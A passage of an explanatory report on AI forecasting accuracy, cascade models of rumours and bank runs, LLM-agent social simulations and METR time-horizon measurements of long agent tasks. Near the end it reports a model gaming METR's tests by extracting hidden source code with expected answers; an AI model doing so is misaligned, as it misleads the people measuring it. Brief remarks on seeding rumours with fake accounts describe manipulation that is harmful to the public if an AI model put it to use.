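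Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance to a strike that happens, 60 per cent to a resignation that doesn't and 20 per cent to a ceasefire that doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The forecaster's score is their average, about 0.14. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100 per cent and 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

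Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races with prices on Polymarket, where people bet on events. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On the day before the November 2026 elections, its forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.086 (lower is better), and Polymarket's prices had an average of 0.101. Both figures assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, although officials had not yet called that race.

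In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 per cent. He won, so they scored 0.23 and 0.32 respectively, where lower is better. But the 16 races were not independent tests. Polls underestimated Democrats in key races that year, so a forecaster who leaned slightly towards Democrats everywhere would have gained in many races.

### ForecastBench and the report of parity

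Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. As Epoch AI explains, it uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. This is an important advantage over backtesting, in which researchers ask about past events and try to hide the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about outcomes often leaks into backtests, and treats claims of AI superiority based on them as inconclusive.

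Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events. When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

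For Cassi's overall score, a one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the direction tested, about 41 per cent of the time. This is compatible with parity but doesn't prove it, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

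### An old baseline and a visible price

The superforecasters made their ForecastBench forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. In practice, superforecasters discuss questions in teams, which earlier research found do better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that so many AI systems enter that one could eventually pass the human score by luck. The firm has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

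The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

A separate objection is that AI systems may repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price on a question's source platform, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a system would perform by copying alone.

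On these questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, to adjust for difficulty. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions for which the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. ForecastBench then converts this to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' index was therefore 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

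| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The institute's own models did little better without the market price than answering 50 per cent every time, which gives an index of 50. Even with the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for chance results from so many tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

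Copying market prices therefore explains much of what ordinary models achieve, but it would not have been enough to reach Cassi's score. It also gave Cassi no advantage over the superforecasters, who saw the prices too. But it limits what we can conclude from the result about questions that nobody is betting on, such as whether a particular official will resign if someone leaks a document. Copying also doesn't help traders, who profit only by knowing something that the price does not already reflect.

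Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that supports the same conclusion. An AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better by departing from the market when they thought it was wrong.

### A fresher human comparison

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that avoid the two main objections to ForecastBench. Ten of its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts until the systems have answered. It then combines the professionals into one team and the ten best AI systems into another. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

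| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In both 2026 tournaments, the gap between the AI systems and the human forecasters was too small to distinguish from zero. The spring tournament had only 99 questions, and its confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so a modest lead for either side remains possible. Still, the results support the institute's report of parity with an up-to-date human baseline. The AI systems could not copy the people they were competing against, though they could have looked up prices on other platforms.

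The result applies to a team of the best specialised systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.1 in the summer, and that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. If that is right, anyone with a subscription will soon be able to get forecasts that once took a team of superforecasters, thousands of dollars and several weeks.

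Human and AI forecasters both do worse when the past is a poor guide. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one, so the forecast's Brier score was (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

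### Forecasting the result of an action

In most forecasting tournaments, forecasters predict what will happen, but a government considering a policy, or a propagandist considering a rumour, needs to know what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that, about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

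A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. For example, a forecaster might say correctly that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. But the opposition may be more likely to win because the economy is already failing, in which case its victory would not cause the recession. To isolate the effect of the victory, the forecaster has to compare futures that are alike in every other important respect. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Few people would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so with some extra computing. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has measured how well it works.

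Vivalt's results give some reason for optimism, because a programme's effect in a randomised trial is this kind of causal quantity. But those models had a detailed plan and a well-defined comparison group. A model forecasting a rumour's effect on an election has neither, and nobody can rerun the election without the rumour to check the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in both.

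## Modelling cascades in networks and economies

A rumour or a panic can spread far beyond the people it first reaches, because people react to one another as well as to the message. Simulated respondents in a single experiment can't capture this, since each answers alone. To predict a cascade, a modeller also has to know who sees whom, and how many others each person needs to see acting before joining in.

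### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. The threshold depends on what the person expects to gain or lose by acting. Someone with a lot to lose from arrest will join a riot only when the crowd is large, and a worker without job security will wait for many colleagues before striking.

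Suppose ten people in a group chat are each deciding whether to repost a rumour about a bank. One will repost it unprompted (threshold 0), another needs to see one other person do it (threshold 1), and so on up to someone who needs to see nine. The first repost triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all ten have reposted. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still reposts, but nobody follows and the rumour stops.

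| Group | Thresholds | Average threshold | People who repost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| One person changed | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Everyone eager, nobody first | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Granovetter's example had 100 people in a square and ended with either 100 rioters or one. He pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds were almost identical. The eager group in the last row is a small version of a case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). The group's members are by far the keenest on average, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

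The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the second group, one person in ten has acted after the first step. Nobody else has a threshold of 1 (a share of 0.1) or lower, so the process stops there.

A survey that measured only the average willingness to repost would therefore miss the individual thresholds, which determine whether the rumour spreads. A propagandist who knew them could restart the rumour in the second group by reposting it from one fake account. With two reposts visible, both people whose threshold is 2 would join in, and the rest would follow. In the original group, a fact-checker could stop the rumour by persuading the person whose threshold is 1 not to repost it.

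Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already active, and m sets how strictly the person keeps to the threshold. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, each person with a threshold of 2 in Granovetter's crowd of 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of joining when only one person was rioting. Someone usually joins before their threshold is reached, so small differences between groups matter much less. A little randomness in individuals can make the group more predictable. It can also start a cascade in a group that has no instigator, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help to explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

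### When a small start spreads widely

People mostly see only their own contacts, except in settings like a group chat, where everyone sees everyone else. Watts (2002) models this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* by giving each person in a network a threshold, which is the fraction of their contacts who must adopt a behaviour before they adopt it too.

When a few adopters are scattered across a large network, hardly anyone has two of them as contacts, so the behaviour can spread only through people who need just one adopting contact. Watts calls these people vulnerable. A person with a threshold of 25 per cent is vulnerable with four contacts but not with five.

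A small seed, meaning a small group of first adopters, can spread widely when each adopter sets off more than one new adopter on average:

(1 ÷ z) × Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > 1

Here k is a number of contacts, pₖ is the share of people who have exactly k contacts, and z is the average number of contacts, or mean degree. The symbol ρₖ is the probability that someone with k contacts adopts after one of those contacts does, and Σ means adding up over every value of k. The formula multiplies by k because a person with many contacts is more likely to be one of the adopter's contacts. It multiplies by k − 1 because that person can pass the behaviour on to every contact except the one it came from.

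In the simplest random network, every pair of people has the same chance of being in contact, so the sum of k(k − 1)pₖ is z². If the probability of sharing is also the same for everyone, the left side of the condition becomes ρz² ÷ z, or ρz.

In a network with a mean degree of 2, if people share a post with probability 0.6 after one contact shares it, each sharer leads to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 new sharers on average, so the post can spread widely. If the probability is 0.3, each sharer leads to only 0.6 new sharers on average. The expected total, including the first sharer, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, however large the network is.

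More contacts do not always make a cascade more likely. The next table applies the condition to random networks in which everyone has a threshold of 25 per cent.

| Average number of contacts | New adopters per adopter | Can a small seed spread widely? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | No |
| 2 | 1.35 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.27 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | No |
| 6 | 0.37 | No |

Watts ran the model 1,000 times on networks of 10,000 people and found that large cascades occurred only when the number of contacts per person fell between a lower and an upper limit. The behaviour runs out of people to reach when people have very few contacts, and when they have many, a single adopter is too small a fraction of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Near the upper limit, cascades were rare but very large. A network in that state can absorb many small shocks before a similar shock sets off a very large cascade.

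The condition applies only to small groups of first adopters. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that a large enough group can set off a large cascade even when the condition fails, because many people then have several adopting contacts at once. The tipping point is the initial share of adopters above which a cascade reaches most of the network. Someone with thousands of fake accounts might exceed that share with a message that would die out if one person posted it.

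### Bank runs

Depositors react both to what they see and to what they expect others to do. Suppose 100 people have each put £1,000 in a bank that can pay only 30 of them at once. The bank has put the rest of their money into long-term loans, and for simplicity, assume these would raise nothing in a forced sale. On a normal day, ten people need cash, and the other 90 do better by leaving their money to earn interest.

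If a depositor expects everyone else to withdraw, joining the queue at a random place gives about a 30 per cent chance of getting the £1,000 back, and waiting gives none. Withdrawing is then sensible even for someone who knows that the bank's loans are sound. If all 100 depositors reason this way, the bank fails, and the run they expected happens because they expected it.

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that the same bank can therefore have two equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In one, only people who need money withdraw, while in the other everyone does. Their model is less drastic than the example because the bank can recover its original investment by selling early, but this is still less than it has promised depositors. The damage also spreads beyond the bank when it recalls loans and interrupts the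 work they were funding.

The model doesn't predict when a run will start. Diamond and Dybvig write that the shift in expectations "could depend on almost anything". A false story could start a run even if few people believed it, as long as many thought others would. This is why bank runs attract people who want to manipulate markets, although attempts to trigger one raise separate questions of evidence.

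Bank runs depend on the first-come, first-served rule. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls this a first-mover advantage, because the people at the front of the queue get everything and those at the back may get nothing. Deposit insurance removes this advantage by paying people wherever they stand in the queue, though depositors with more than the insured amount still have a reason to run. A bank can also announce that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals, so it never has to sell its loans at a loss. Diamond and Dybvig found that this works well when the number of people who really need cash is predictable, and that government insurance can do better when it isn't.

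### Defaults between firms

Firms that owe one another money can fail in sequence without anybody panicking. Suppose a supplier's assets exceed its debts by £2.5 million, and five customers owe it £2 million each. The supplier can survive one default, but two would cost it £4 million and make it insolvent. Its creditors would then lose money, and any whose losses exceeded their reserves would also fail.

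This is a threshold model in which the supplier's threshold is two customers out of five. If two customers owed the same £10 million, a single default would be enough to make the supplier fail. If creditors could recover half of each debt, three of the five customers would have to default. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* notes that researchers have used Watts's model extensively to study contagion in financial networks and information on social networks.

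A supplier that spreads its credit among more customers is better protected against the failure of any one of them, but more customers can cause it losses. The table of contacts above shows both effects. Failures can spread through a few links, while many small links absorb them unless several failures happen at once.

The spread of defaults is easier to model than the spread of a rumour in one respect, because each firm's threshold for failure follows from its accounts. A regulator that knew every debt and every firm's reserves could calculate which firms would fail after a given default. An outsider would have to guess most of these numbers, and firms might change them during a crisis by selling assets or refusing new credit.

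### The same start with different endings

Even a perfect model of how posts spread can leave the outcome of a single cascade uncertain. In the earlier example, each sharer set off 1.2 new ones on average. If people decide independently, a single first sharer starts a wide cascade only about 31 per cent of the time. In the other 69 per cent of cases, the first few contacts happen to decline and the post dies out. A forecaster who knew this would correctly give every such post a 31 per cent chance. Their average Brier score would be 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent.

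In real life a song or a post is released only once, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by creating several separate copies of the same market. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

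Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. Since the songs and the kinds of people were the same in every world, any large difference between the worlds had to come from people influencing one another.

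In every world, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The songs that became hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

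Salganik and colleagues call this inherent unpredictability, because more information about the songs or the listeners would not remove it. Their market lacked the advertising and critics of a real one, and they expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment. A propagandist who ranks messages well by appeal therefore has better odds of choosing a successful one, but still cannot know which will take off.

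This gives limited protection, however, because a propagandist can try more than once. If each post has a 31 per cent chance of starting a wide cascade, ten independent posts have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one. False signals of popularity may also help. *Leading the Herd Astray* reversed the songs' true popularity in a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

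Online sharing is also hard to model because researchers seldom know people's thresholds. *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of online adoption, follows Watts in dividing people into innovators, who adopt unprompted; vulnerable people, who adopt after one contact has; and stable people, who need more than one. But someone who adopts after three contacts have done so may have needed all three, or may have been slow to notice the first.

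The rules people follow may also differ between platforms. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reviews evidence that the fraction of a person's contacts who had to be using Skype before that person adopted it did not depend on how many contacts the person had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because they received more messages and had less attention for each. A model fitted to one platform could therefore fail on the other.

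### Predicting cascades among AI agents

In the same study, published in November 2026, Baumann and Starnini avoided the problem of unknown thresholds by studying AI agents, which they could question as often as they liked. All the agents ran on one small language model, Mistral 7B. No people took part, so the results describe only how this model behaves in a network.

The researchers first measured a single agent. They told the model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and said how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The model had to say yes or no to sharing the post. For each combination, such as 3 supporters among 12 accounts, they asked 200 times and recorded the proportion of yes answers. They tested 147 numbers of followed accounts, from 1 to 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts.

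This gave them f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares a post when m of them have shared it. An agent may get several chances, since it reconsiders each time another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If the probabilities of sharing at the first three chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the agent declines all three with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, so it shares with probability 0.685.

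Baumann and Starnini then put F into an existing theory of cascades. The theory starts with an estimate of how likely any contact is to have shared, and uses F to calculate how likely an agent is to share in response. The result becomes the new estimate, and the calculation repeats until the estimate stops changing. The final estimate is then used to calculate the final size of the cascade without further queries to the model.

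Researchers tested the theory's predictions on networks of 1,000 agents, with the language model making every decision. They used three kinds of network and usually ran 100 cascades from each of 12 seed sizes. The theory predicted the cascades' final sizes well. It also predicted the tipping points, defined as the seed size needed to reach at least half of the agents. On a random network with a mean degree of 5, the tipping point ranged from about 6 per cent of agents for one post to 21 per cent for another. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly more easily than predicted.

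### Why the number of contacts mattered

Watts's model assumes that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted, so an agent that followed this rule would treat 2 sharers out of 10 the same as 20 out of 100. The Mistral agents instead shared with a probability of at most 0.01 in the first case and between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. The next table shows that they did not respond only to the number of sharers either.

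| Contacts | Share of contacts needed for an even chance of sharing | Number of contacts this represents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Well-connected agents need a smaller fraction of sharers to persuade them, and ignoring this pattern led to large errors. Baumann and Starnini repeated the prediction with responses averaged across all the numbers of contacts in a network, counting each number equally. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, only 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94 per cent of the average. The average therefore made the whole population look too easy to persuade. It predicted that almost any seed would set off a wide cascade, whereas the agents needed a seed of roughly 6 to 15 per cent. Other ways of averaging also left errors.

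The averaged response could also underestimate how far a post would spread. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. The averaged response gave a probability of 0.45. On a sparse network with a mean degree of 2, the gun post could spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent, but the averaged response did not predict this cascade. The direction of the error depends on the post, so no fixed correction would remove it.

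The success of the full method is less surprising. As Baumann and Starnini point out, the agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their decisions. Agents with memories, different personalities or knowledge of who had shared a post would require many more measurements. The researchers also used one prompt and artificial networks, and didn't test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual result.

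Imprecise estimates of the sharing probability are a further limit. In the random network with a mean degree of 2, a sharing probability of exactly 0.5 would put a post on the boundary between dying out and spreading. An estimate from 200 answers would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.57, so each sharer could produce an average of anywhere from 0.86 to 1.14 new sharers. Researchers can narrow the interval by asking a language model another 10,000 times, which they can't do with a person.

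For populations of AI agents, though, the method could help both defenders and attackers. It identifies the agents whose responses matter most, which on uneven networks are the best connected. Baumann and Starnini suggest auditing these agents first. An attacker who knew the model, its instructions and the network could use the same calculation to choose targets.

### Simulated societies

Larger simulations let agents do more than share posts. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which agents with different backgrounds change their surroundings through their actions, then respond to those changes in the next round. A researcher can copy the simulation partway through, change a policy in one copy, and compare the outcomes. Economic versions use households and firms as agents.

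*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 7 million posts by 32,000 AI agents on Chirper.ai, a social network with no human users. As people do, the agents tended to follow others who were like them, and connected agents became more alike over time. Agents with no assigned personality also grew more similar to their contacts, which suggests that the agents were influencing one another.

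The network the agents formed was only partly human-like. Unusually many agents had between about 10 and 25 connections. It also lacked a clear "small-world" structure, in which people form close clusters but short chains of acquaintances still connect almost everyone. Both features affect how far a cascade travels, so a simulation could have believable users and still mispredict the spread of a rumour.

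*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents directly with people. It repeated an earlier human experiment in which hundreds of players on a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and the cooperator got nothing.

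The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human average. In both populations, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The next table compares how often individuals cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
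| Fixed, with unequal numbers of neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid with neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Unequal numbers, reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The AI averages were within 10 percentage points of the human ones, but in three of the four networks the agents differed from one another less than half as much as people did. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random improved the match in some respects but didn't correct this. The similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had selected the model for its match to human averages on the fixed grid.

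A cascade model is seriously flawed if the people in it vary too little. The rumour reached all ten people in the group chat because their thresholds ran from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5. If five had a threshold of 4 and five a threshold of 5, the average would be the same but nobody would repost. A simulation with realistic averages could therefore miss a real panic because it contained no unusually nervous people to start one.

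### Robustness audits

Results can also depend on details that have nothing to do with society, such as the format of a prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten rounds of a similar cooperation game. Their instructions always described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, but the researchers wrote the description as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

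A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 and one format could easily mistake the format's effect for a finding about cooperation. Ye and colleagues therefore call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary the model, wording, memory, network and rules of interaction, and report which results survive. They want the strictest audits for simulations that guide policy, and lighter ones for those that only suggest ideas. This standard seems reasonable, but passing an audit would show only that a result was stable, since a simulation could be wrong about people in the same way under every wording.

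In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested behavioural rules by adding them one at a time to the agents' instructions and comparing each simulation with an otherwise identical one that lacked the rule. Of 23 rules in four simulated settings, 12 had a clear effect in the direction the researchers had predicted. Some results depended on the wording, and different phrasings of a rule about disliking inequality could push the outcome in opposite directions.

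One setting was supposed to produce cascades of cooperation, in which generous agents inspire others. Some rules did raise contributions, but records of the agents' actions showed that the increase could appear in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others gave. The agents were following the new instruction, and no behaviour had yet spread between them. Someone who looked only at the totals might have reported a cascade. Liu and colleagues recommend using these simulations to refine explanations before testing them on people, not to replace those tests.

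### Forecasting real cascades

None of the results above shows a simulation forecasting a real cascade among people before it happened. Baumann and Starnini predicted cascades among their own AI agents and say tests on real social networks are still needed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reproduced an experiment whose results they already had.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to forecasting. They used simulated households to estimate a consumer confidence index and simulated firms to estimate a purchasing managers' index, which tracks business conditions. Both estimates covered periods after the model's training data ended, and such estimates could help a finance ministry waiting for official figures. But both indices combine the answers of many separate respondents, so a simulation could estimate them well without capturing how fear spreads between households or firms.

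A direct test would be to take several hundred new posts, publish a probability that each will reach a certain number of people, and later check which ones did. The results should be compared with those of a simple forecast, such as one based on how far the same account's earlier posts had spread. The test should cover many posts because even a perfect model will often be wrong about a single one.

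## Carrying out long plans

A forecast of how people will react is useful only to someone who can act on it, and acting on it often takes weeks or months. A vaccination drive or an influence operation takes hundreds of small decisions, many of which depend on earlier ones. AI agents have become much better at long tasks, but most of the evidence comes from software development, where a program can check the result within seconds.

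### How errors add up

An agent running the six-week vaccination drive described earlier first has to break the goal into steps it can carry out. If it promises a clinic 400 patients in the fourth week, it has to remember the promise when it divides up the advertising budget. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent keeps notes and has to consult the right ones. It also has to notice when something fails. If the letters go out and nobody books, it must work out whether the letter or the booking page is at fault, and fix that part without disrupting the rest of the drive.

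Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the plan. The plan's chance of success is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

Checking for errors can raise this figure considerably. If the agent catches a share d of its errors and redoes each of those steps once, a step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × d × 0.98.

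| Share of errors caught | 50 steps succeed | 200 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2% |
| Half | 60% | 13% |
| 90 per cent | 89% | 62% |
| All | 98% | 92% |

In long plans, catching mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If two agents make mistakes at the same rate, one that catches 90 per cent of them is slightly more likely to complete 200 steps without an uncaught mistake than one that catches half is to complete 50.

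The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can repair them. An agent that has misunderstood who is eligible for a vaccine will probably make the same mistake when it checks its work, and it can't recall 10,000 letters it has already sent. But many real errors don't ruin a plan, since a vaccination drive can succeed even if one advertisement is dull.

### Time horizons

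The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

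p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives p = 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, an agent that answers a thousand strangers online is not carrying out a long plan.

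Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, the longest METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. It would grow less than fourfold at the longer-run doubling time of about 196 days that METR (2026) published in January.

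The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, some of which are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

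Long tasks were also scarce in the set that METR used for most of 2026. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis noticeably change the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

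Cheating caused even more uncertainty in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

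### A coin flip is not enough

A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for many plans. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in early 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only about 1.5 hours at 80 per cent.

If agents made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, their chance of an error-free run would halve every 12 hours and would still be 80 per cent after nearly 4 hours (12 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The actual 80 per cent figure is less than half of that, which suggests that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

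METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed tasks but not with those the agent never completes. An operator would therefore gain more from knowing which steps an agent can't do than its average reliability.

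### Simulated businesses and freelance work

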